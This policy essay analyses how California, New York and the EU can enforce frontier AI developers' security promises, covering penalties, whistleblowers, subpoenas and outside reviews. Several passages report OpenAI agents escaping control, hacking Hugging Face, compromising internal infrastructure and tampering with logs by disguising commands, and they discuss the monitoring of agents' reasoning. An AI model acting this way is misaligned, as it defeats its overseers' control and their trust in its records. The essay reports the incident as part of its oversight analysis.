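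Several critics want to keep the power and add rules to it. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Neither proposal refers to a developer's published security standards. Congress could let the Commerce Department suspend the use of a model, inside the company as well as outside, when an examiner finds that its weights lack a protection the developer has promised. It could also require the department to lift the order once the examiner confirms the repair.

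## The case for limited penalties, and whether fines make developers promise less

A developer that could be fined up to $1 million for breaking its two-person rule can avoid the fine by preventing 40 engineers from copying the weights without a second person, or by deleting the rule from its framework. People who favour small penalties expect many developers to delete the rule.

Trade associations have fought large penalties hardest. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's original RAISE bill, according to Kiowa County Press. CCIA, another trade association, pointed out that the bill's penalties were far heavier than California's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York later cut both figures by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. California had already cut its own penalties by the same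 proportion in SB 53. The California Assembly lists that cut alongside an amendment exempting false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which brings SB 53 closer to the view that penalties should be for deliberate deceit. The EU's AI Office tends to favour cooperation and prefers to start with private discussions.

Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest argument against rigid commitments. He led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and says his views are his own. He is writing about companies' voluntary promises, but a fine would make such promises even more rigid.

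### Why restraint might be right

It seems unfair to punish a company for crossing a threshold that nobody knows how to measure. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that recursive self-improvement and loss of control have no agreed measure. The proposal's liability provisions also depend on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice within five months of the February rewrite, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is a good reason not to fine a developer for an honest misjudgement about how much a model speeds up research, but it does not justify excusing a missing security control, because anyone with access to the systems can count the accounts that can read the weights.

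No company can reliably keep out the strongest state attackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that security level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable chance that, within two years, the company will reach capabilities for which its old policy would have called for protection against states. He sees no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

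A fine would achieve little if a developer had good defences and a foreign intelligence service still got through. But Karnofsky's argument is partly about how much security measures would slow a company down. Stronger security is possible if the company accepts delays, and the public might accept them even when a company in a race won't. A regulator can also penalise missing controls rather than successful thefts, to avoid punishing a developer for an attack nobody could have stopped.

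Enforceable promises can also draw effort towards the wrong defences. Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy led it to concentrate on a few measures to protect model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. Fines for failing to carry out published measures would give developers even more reason to concentrate on those measures.

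Fear of liability may discourage honesty too. California's complaint relies on OpenAI's own admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times, and the next company that a state questions may count such incidents less carefully. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think the company's decisions were unreasonable. That pressure came from a policy that would have required a pause. A pause would cost far more than $1 million, so fines of the present size should distort judgements much less.

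Lawsuits can also reveal information. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*) that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that this can happen only if the case doesn't settle first.

OpenAI complains that California has singled it out over a problem every laboratory shares. This is a weak legal defence but a better policy argument. If a state fines the company that published most about its failures, rivals learn to publish less. The fined company may also fall behind while it repairs its security. OpenAI says it wants "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Rules that bind every developer would address the unfairness better than sparing one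 developer a penalty. Until such rules exist, an order against OpenAI could serve as a warning to its rivals, Myrow suggests.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some kinds of liability if it meets a stated condition, such as following a recognised security standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act, passed in 2018, provides one for ordinary cybersecurity. When hackers steal personal information from a business and the victims sue it for poor security, the business has a defence if it wrote, maintained and complied with a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Accepted frameworks include one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The law also considers the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data, and gives the business a year to catch up when a framework changes.

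Ohio doesn't require anyone to have such a programme, but only a business that has one and follows it can use the defence. The developer with the 40 engineers couldn't use it, because it has a good programme on paper but ignores it.

Ohio's design would need changes to work for frontier AI. It protects businesses from negligence claims and similar private suits over personal information, whereas the attorney general enforces SB 53's penalties, which often concern model weights. It also depends on recognised standards, and RAND has warned that its own benchmarks for protecting weights aren't a compliance regime. A state could begin with controls that existing security standards cover, such as access rights and logging, and leave defence against foreign intelligence services outside the safe harbour until a suitable standard exists.

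Another kind of safe harbour protects companies that report incidents promptly. Under a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, nobody can sue a company for submitting a required report or use the report as evidence in court, though litigants can still seek the company's underlying records. A similar rule for stolen weights would remove one reason to stay silent without excusing the carelessness that allowed the theft. But legislators would have to define a reportable incident, and Khan notes that four years after Congress passed the 2022 law, the government still hadn't settled that definition.

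Total immunity has little support. Even OpenAI's federal proposal, published in June 2026, calls for liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". Khan points out that the proposal states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard.

### How vague the promises already were

If fines make developers promise less, their frameworks should have been more precise before the fines applied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline, because it scored frameworks that date from before SB 53 took effect. It covered 12 companies and used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment, and "we may" scored lower than "we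 will". Two researchers from SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, did the initial scoring and two others reviewed every score.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent, xAI 16 and Cohere, in last place, 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best commitment among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

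Scores for security measures varied the most. Amazon scored 74 per cent for almost three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 per cent because they described the protections for their current or next level in detail, but not those for more dangerous models. xAI scored zero after stating only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". No company scored above 50 per cent for showing that its measures would meet its own security target.

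The scores rate documents rather than security, so a company with excellent defences but a terse framework would do badly. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Still, most of these promises were vague before any state could impose a fine for breaking them, so fear of fines can't be the main reason for the vagueness. Amazon's example also shows that a large company can publish precise security commitments.

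### Which commitments developers weakened

Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and Anthropic keeps a public record of its own changes. These are the main revisions that affected security or the thresholds and checks connected with it:

| Date | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to protect its less capable models from distillation (training another model on their outputs). Replaced detailed security requirements for more capable models with broader goals. | The less capable models weren't yet dangerous, and broader goals would be easier to adapt. |
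| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders compromised by a state, from its main security standard. It had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. | Few employees could steal the weights, and the dangers it had in mind mostly didn't depend on theft. |
| August 2025 | xAI | Made outside testing of its safeguards optional. | No clear reason. |
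| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removed the example of a doubled pace from its threshold for AI research. Allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with competitors'. | No clear reason. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Turned protection against state attackers from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. Dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make a model safe. | One company can't achieve this alone, and stopping while others continue could make the world less safe. |

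The changes are smaller than they may look. GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had in February 2026, and that an escape clause had made the earlier commitments conditional. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public document while improving its private practice.

The May 2025 change matters most for systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from such a model was sabotage by the model itself rather than theft. That reasoning leaves out the risk that someone steals the model to build a better one, and that risk is Google's main reason for recommending stronger security.

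### Competition or liability

Most of these changes came before state fines were possible. Anthropic made the first about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when no state had a frontier AI law. xAI and Google DeepMind made theirs before Newsom signed SB 53. By then the EU's security duty applied and California's bill was well advanced, so lawyers may have influenced the wording, but neither company faced a fine under either law.

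Competition, by contrast, appears in the documents themselves. Anthropic's original 2023 policy let it loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if any competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) criticised this clause in April 2025, before any state had passed a frontier AI law. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

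Karnofsky puts more emphasis on correcting flaws in the policy's design, which he says was his main reason for pushing for the rewrite for about a year. Neither he nor Kaplan mentions fines, but this is weak evidence, because a company has little reason to admit that it weakened a promise to avoid liability. Still, liability would be an odd explanation for the February change. Anthropic had already moved its SB 53 duties into a separate document, so breaking the promise to pause carried little risk of a fine when the company gave it up.

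The creation of that separate document in December 2025 is the best evidence that liability changes what developers do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise, and wrote that "all covered models will be legally held to this standard". In December it published the *Frontier Compliance Framework* to comply with the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that this left the detailed promises voluntary and made a much thinner document binding.

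Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most important measures, rather than expand it to cover every legal duty. It also says the compliance framework covers how it protects model weights, so the binding document does address security. But OpenAI has split its documents in the same way, and both companies give AI research less prominence in their compliance documents than in their voluntary ones. A careful lawyer would recommend this arrangement to any developer, because it limits what a state can enforce while letting the company keep its more ambitious statements.

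So competition seems to have weakened developers' promises, while liability affected which ones they put in a binding document. The evidence comes from only a few companies, and nobody can observe what they would have promised without the laws.

### Making silence costly

When a law fines only broken promises, developers can reduce their risk of being fined by promising less. Legislators can change that by setting a minimum for what developers must publish. A statute could require every large developer to state how many people can copy its weights, how many must approve each access, and how it checks that they gave approval. The developer in the example could still abandon its two-person rule, but it would have to publish the new number of approvals required.

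Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require practices that some companies already follow than practices that none do. A company could score 54 per cent by copying its peers, which suggests that legislators have plenty of existing practices to choose from. Gallagher would leave the details to specialists, as happens in accounting.

Ayobami also wants the law to set capability thresholds and what developers must do at each. One of his examples is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic itself abandoned that threshold in February 2026, so a law that copied it in 2025 would have stopped matching the company's policy the next year. Basic rules about who can copy a file are less likely to become outdated.

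**Published reasons** make it harder to weaken a promise unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues recommend logging each change with a rationale, and in a later revision of their study they praise the public explanation that accompanied Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. SB 53 lets a developer justify a change after making it and doesn't require the justification to be good. A stricter law could require notice before a developer weakens a security commitment and keep the old commitment in force until the notice period ends. Karnofsky worries about rules that outlive their usefulness, so the law could also let a developer switch immediately to a control that protects the weights at least as well.

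**Penalties for vagueness** would apply when a framework is too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer has followed it. The SaferAI scores show that outsiders can grade clarity, but also that grading involves judgement, so an immediate fine would be unfair. A regulator could instead identify the passage it can't check and give the developer a deadline to rewrite it. If the developer again wrote "appropriate access controls", the regulator could fine it for the vague wording without first finding out how many engineers could copy the weights.

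## Whether regulators can find and prove a shortfall

A regulator could prove the case of the 40 engineers with two documents: the developer's promise that two people approve every access to its weights, and a list of the accounts that can read them. The promise may be public, but the list is inside the company. The case fails unless somebody notices the problem and tells a regulator, and the regulator then obtains the list, understands it and shows that it contradicts the promise.

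### Noticing a weakness that has hurt nobody

When thieves steal payment-card numbers, banks soon see the fraudulent purchases. Stolen model weights produce no such signal. The developer keeps its own copy, and its model runs as before. A foreign laboratory that uses the stolen system only for its own research doesn't have to release anything an outsider could trace to the theft. Even a surprisingly good new model from that laboratory would prove little, because its researchers may have done good work.

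The developer's best chance is to catch the copying as it happens, for example by spotting an unusually large transfer of data. This is harder with insiders, because if one of the 40 engineers copies the weights, the transfer may look like the ordinary work of moving a model between machines. If the developer keeps a log, it would record who made the copy, but someone still has to read it. The missing second approval is far easier to find than a theft, since an inspector could check for it on any day.

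People can also notice a problem without understanding what it means. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team saw in late May that agents were reaching the internet, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If a company's own staff can underrate such a warning, a regulator can't count on hearing about it.

Outsiders have tried to judge security from what companies publish. In 2023 AI companies began making a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect model weights. Researchers later used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. The average across all eight commitments was 54 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent. On weight security the average was 17 per cent, the lowest of the eight, and 11 companies scored zero. A company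 that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it could also score zero.

Those promises predate every state frontier AI law. SaferAI's 2025 scores are more recent, but they are based on the wording of frameworks. Neither study tested any developer's defences, so neither would help a regulator much in court.

### Which employees California law protects

Outsiders see so little that California would most likely learn of the 40 engineers from an employee. Whether that employee could safely speak up depends partly on what the developer had promised. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own framework or make misleading statements about it, so the general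 law now protects employees who report either. SB 53 also protects employees who warn about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but only if they are "covered employees", whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents.

An engineer on a product team who reported the 40 accounts would therefore be protected if the framework contained the two-person rule. If the framework contained no commitments about approvals, the engineer might have no violation to report. To be protected, the engineer would then have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, arising from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. So a vague framework also makes it riskier for a developer's staff to report weak security.

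It isn't clear who is covered. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety team. It expects that a court may have to decide.

The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrow wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Earlier drafts had protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. When the newspaper asked Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, why the wording had changed, he said he couldn't recall the details. The newspaper concluded that the final law protects only people in safety roles, and mostly after harm has occurred.

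That conclusion is too pessimistic about ordinary employees, who can rely on the general law when they report a broken framework, even if no one has been hurt. But it is right about contractors, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds consultants and external auditors to the list of people left out. The gap is serious because developers often hire contractors to test their models' safety, and an auditor is the sort of person who might find the 40 accounts. According to LawAI, New York's general law is broader and extends to contractors and to dangers that break no law.

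Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower wording to the San Francisco Public Press by saying companies had feared that if too many people qualified, some would abuse the protection and expose trade secrets. That fear makes sense for public disclosures, which SB 53 doesn't expressly protect anyway, but it is a weaker reason to deny contractors protection when they report confidentially to the attorney general. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and could do the same for contractors' reports.

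Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, send them monthly updates and brief the board every quarter. LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who had made a report, particularly if few people can use the channel. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum for other breaches. An employee's lawsuit for damages is a bigger threat to the company, but the employee may have more to lose. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff had to agree not to criticise the company or lose all their shares in it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 doesn't mention that kind of pressure.

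### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he was told verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he was given no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he was told that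 he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it.

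OpenAI said in a statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter that developers must preserve the ability to monitor their models. It declined to discuss details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reasons.

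The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have a sound reason to dismiss someone and a good privacy reason not to publish it, but withholding the reason would also hide a pretext.

California's whistleblower laws may not have covered these conversations anyway, because they protect reports to the government or to people inside the company with the authority to act, and METR is a private organisation. Korbak's internal warnings would have a better claim, but he would need to have reasonably believed that they revealed a violation of law or, if he was a covered employee, a catastrophic danger. Losing the ability to read agents' reasoning might not break any law unless OpenAI had promised to preserve it.

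The researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know which conversation Korbak lost his job over may avoid outside evaluators. The state would then lose one of the few ways information about a developer's security gets outside the company.

### California's subpoena and OpenAI's answers

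A regulator that has heard of a problem still needs documents. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to International Business Times UK, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company would provide information about the incident and its response.

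Less than seven weeks later, the state sued. The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. By the state's account, the company sent public material, such as blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office, and called the company's work since the attack extensive and transparent. The quoted reply doesn't address the allegation about redacted messages.

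Seven weeks is a short time to answer a broad subpoena, and companies often hand over documents in stages, so a thin first response doesn't prove obstruction. But OpenAI had already investigated the Hugging Face attack and written a 38-page report on it, so it should have been able to produce at least those records quickly.

Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. California's investigation therefore uncovered more than 50 incidents that the public hadn't heard about. But the count alone is of limited use, because without dates and logs the state can't tell which safeguards failed or whether an incident contradicted a promise in force at the time.

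California makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but may not know first-hand. Suing gives the state stronger tools for getting evidence, such as questioning witnesses under oath and asking the judge to order OpenAI to produce unredacted documents, under conditions that keep them from competitors. The state also took a risk by suing before it had the records, since they may not support all its allegations.

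Companies have a reason to redact, since anyone who holds their security details becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers had attacked it persistently from early May, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. That danger justifies keeping the details from the public, but an attorney general needs them to test a security promise. New York's original RAISE bill would have given its attorney general access to the unredacted text of developers' safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version instead assigned a new office to receive developers' reports.

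### What outside reviewers could see at OpenAI

OpenAI has let in several groups of outside reviewers since July, on terms that it negotiated with each:

| Review | Reviewers and time | What they could examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research; six days over three visits | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | No use of the main model involved; safeguards and planned repairs out of scope |
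| Pilot review of monitoring | One each from METR and Redwood; 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Reviewers did not verify the repairs; only a broad summary made public |
| Assessments announced in November | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire; four months for Apollo | Differs for each group | OpenAI can withhold some information and choose which staff Apollo may interview |

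The first review left out much of what a regulator would need to enforce a security standard. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. It also excluded events after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that this later compromise was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was.

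Within those limits OpenAI cooperated well. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the reviewers back twice, let them question nine of its researchers and supplied far more data when they asked. The extra time changed the findings. The team had about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. A company that wanted a shallower report could have stopped after the first visit.

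The records were also hard to read because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The team therefore delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing, and nobody noticed at first that one analysis had missed a large amount of data. The agents had also tampered with the evidence by disguising at least one command as another in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the reviewers found only small tests of the technique. A defence lawyer would use both problems to challenge the evidence.

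The reviewers depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. METR acknowledges in its report that the team considered whether a harsh account would discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though the team stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't face that dilemma, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

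The pilot review went deeper. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose anything it removed. This arrangement protects secrets and probably gets flaws repaired, but the summary would give a regulator little usable evidence.

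In September, Altman promised assessors access like an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the November terms fall short. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, and OpenAI says METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the information about these limits comes from OpenAI and the assessors. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

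### Staff and expertise in California, New York and Brussels

The California attorney general's department, one of two offices that share the work, asked for $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds for its duties under SB 53, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. It expected to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants. METR's team used more than $250,000 in computing credits in six days, so a similar investigation could exhaust the consulting budget unless the company paid for the computing.

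The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, is much larger. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists 1,914 positions and $3 billion for it in the governor's proposed budget for 2026–27. Of that money, $2.4 billion is for grants and disaster funding, so the totals are a poor guide to the office's expertise in AI. LawAI says both offices need access to specialists, and notes that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

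The **New York** Department of Financial Services is still hiring the team that will carry out the RAISE Act, and has advertised for assistant directors for policy and for operations. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the team may still be learning the job when the first reports arrive. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the new office can make rules, and the office might use that power to specify what a description of security must contain.

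The European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025. These staff also work on research funding and general AI policy, so the Office probably still has fewer than the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommended. The Decoder reports that METR already gives the Office technical support, so a European inquiry into OpenAI might rely on an organisation that OpenAI has also invited in as an assessor.

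All four offices have to recruit from a small pool. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on California's law, has since joined the state's emergency office. Another, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, has gone to OpenAI.

### Showing that a standard was broken

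In a civil case, the state generally has to show that a violation is more likely than not. To prove a breach of the two-person rule, it might need only the list of accounts and a witness to explain it. A claim that security is "roughly in line with" RAND's level 4 would be much harder to disprove, because the level describes attackers whom a system can *probably* stop.

The state could hire hackers to simulate an attack. If they got in, the developer could reply that the word "probably" in the standard allows for an occasional failure, or that its defences had been stronger on the date in question. If they failed, the state would have learned little, since a foreign intelligence service may be more capable than any team the state could hire. The trial would come down to competing expert testimony, and the developer's experts would know the system far better than the state's.

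SB 53 doesn't resolve this. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law only "partial" on security because it requires developers to describe their cybersecurity but specifies no threat model (which attackers the defences must stop). Without one, a developer that can keep out ordinary criminals may argue that it has done everything it described, even if a spy could steal the weights.

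A regulator can also lose a good case because it lacks records from the time of the violation. A developer may change its framework in March and cut the number of accounts in April, after hearing that someone has complained. To prove a violation in February, the state needs the framework and access list from February. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish in redacted form, but it doesn't require them to keep old access lists.

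Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie report, expect some early decisions to shape California's system for years, including how detailed frameworks are and how officials sort incoming information about incidents. The stronger system they call for to evaluate models and assess developers will take time to build, but verification for model weights could start with something simpler. If developers had to keep dated lists of every account that can read the weights, an examiner could compare the list from February with what the developer had promised at the time, and the state wouldn't have to rely only on the testimony of the engineer who tipped it off.

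## Whether the penalties are large enough to change conduct

A dated list of accounts can prove that 40 engineers could copy the weights without a second person's approval. But the developer may have already known that and decided that fixing it would cost more than the likely fine. Economists who study law enforcement have a simple test for whether a fine would change that decision.

### When a fine deters

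According to *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a company will break a rule if *g* > *p* × *f*, where *g* is its gain from breaking the rule, *p* is the chance of a penalty and *f* is the fine. The gain can be money saved by skipping a precaution, such as pollution-control equipment. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) revived it for modern economics.

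Suppose a developer would have to rebuild its research systems to enforce two-person approval. Postponing the work would save it $50 million but carry a one-in-ten chance of a fine. A $100 million fine wouldn't deter the developer, because the expected cost is only $10 million. The fine would have to exceed $500 million for the expected cost to outweigh the savings.

Penalising careful developers by mistake also weakens deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell explain in *Law, Public Enforcement of* (2008). If a developer that upgraded on time still faced a 2 per cent chance of a fine, postponing would add only eight percentage points to its risk, and the fine would have to exceed $625 million to deter postponement. Very large fines can also make a penalty less likely. Polinsky and Shavell note that juries may become less willing to convict and offenders may try harder to avoid detection.

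### How the maximum fines compare

The table applies the one-in-ten chance to the highest fine under each law. The EU rows use Anthropic's revenue.

| Law | Highest fine | Expected cost | What it would take to exceed $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 | More than 500 violations |
| Amended RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $100,000 or $300,000 | 168 violations |
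| Proposed RAISE Act 2.0, over 30 days | $30 million for a first violation, $90 million for a later one | $3 million or $9 million | More than 500 days, or 167 days for a later violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $250 | More than 200,000 violations by one defendant |
| EU AI Act, on 2025 revenue | About $138 million | About $14 million | Out of reach for one fine |
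| EU AI Act, on a year at the current rate | About $2 billion | About $200 million | One fine of about a quarter of the maximum |

Only the penalty in the last row comes close to solving the problem with a single fine. It is based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts at $16.8 billion. On the same basis, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) implies a maximum penalty of about $1.2 billion for OpenAI.

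But the AI Act bases its 3 per cent on revenue in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a leaked prospectus cited in Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Anthropic could therefore be fined at most about $138 million in December 2026, and the developer in the illustration would still postpone the upgrade. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much in 2025, so its maximum fine is roughly $400 million.

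Anthropic's maximum fine will rise sharply in January, when it will be based on 2026 revenue. The company's reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3 per cent of that alone is about $1 billion. The Commission must still keep a fine proportionate to the infringement's gravity and duration, so a first offender would probably pay much less than the maximum.

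### What counts as one violation

SB 53's effect depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Under its penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a court might treat the false two-person claim and the failure to follow the framework as two violations and impose up to $2 million. Counting each of the 40 accounts as a violation would raise the maximum to $40 million, and counting each day for a year would raise it to $365 million. The maximum would exceed $500 million only if the court multiplied accounts by days, which would bring it to $14.6 billion.

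No court appears to have counted violations of SB 53 yet, but California courts have often counted violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which, like SB 53, doesn't define what constitutes one violation. According to Tushnet (2012), the count depends on the type of violation, the number of victims and how often the defendant repeated the conduct.

When a California trial court penalised the online retailer Overstock for misleading price comparisons, it considered counting violations by day, by sale, or by each Californian who had viewed the prices. It chose days because the other two would have produced excessive penalties, according to Legal Newsline's *Appellate court upholds $6.8 million penalty against Overstock.com*. The court charged $1,000 a day for each of three types of violation, plus $500 a day for failing to create controls to prevent them, for a total of $6,828,000 (California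 Court of Appeal, *People v. Overstock.com, Inc*, 2017). At the combined rate of $3,500 a day, a security lapse lasting a year would cost about $1.3 million.

Counting each communication as a violation produces much larger penalties. California sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon for hiding the risks of surgical mesh. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* reports that the trial court found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, and charged $1,250 for each, nearly $344 million in total. An appeal court removed the penalties for conversations between sales staff and doctors, which left $302 million. The company argued that it had no fair notice that a penalty could be so large, but the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J $302 Million Pelvic Mesh Fine a Skip for Supreme Court* (2023).

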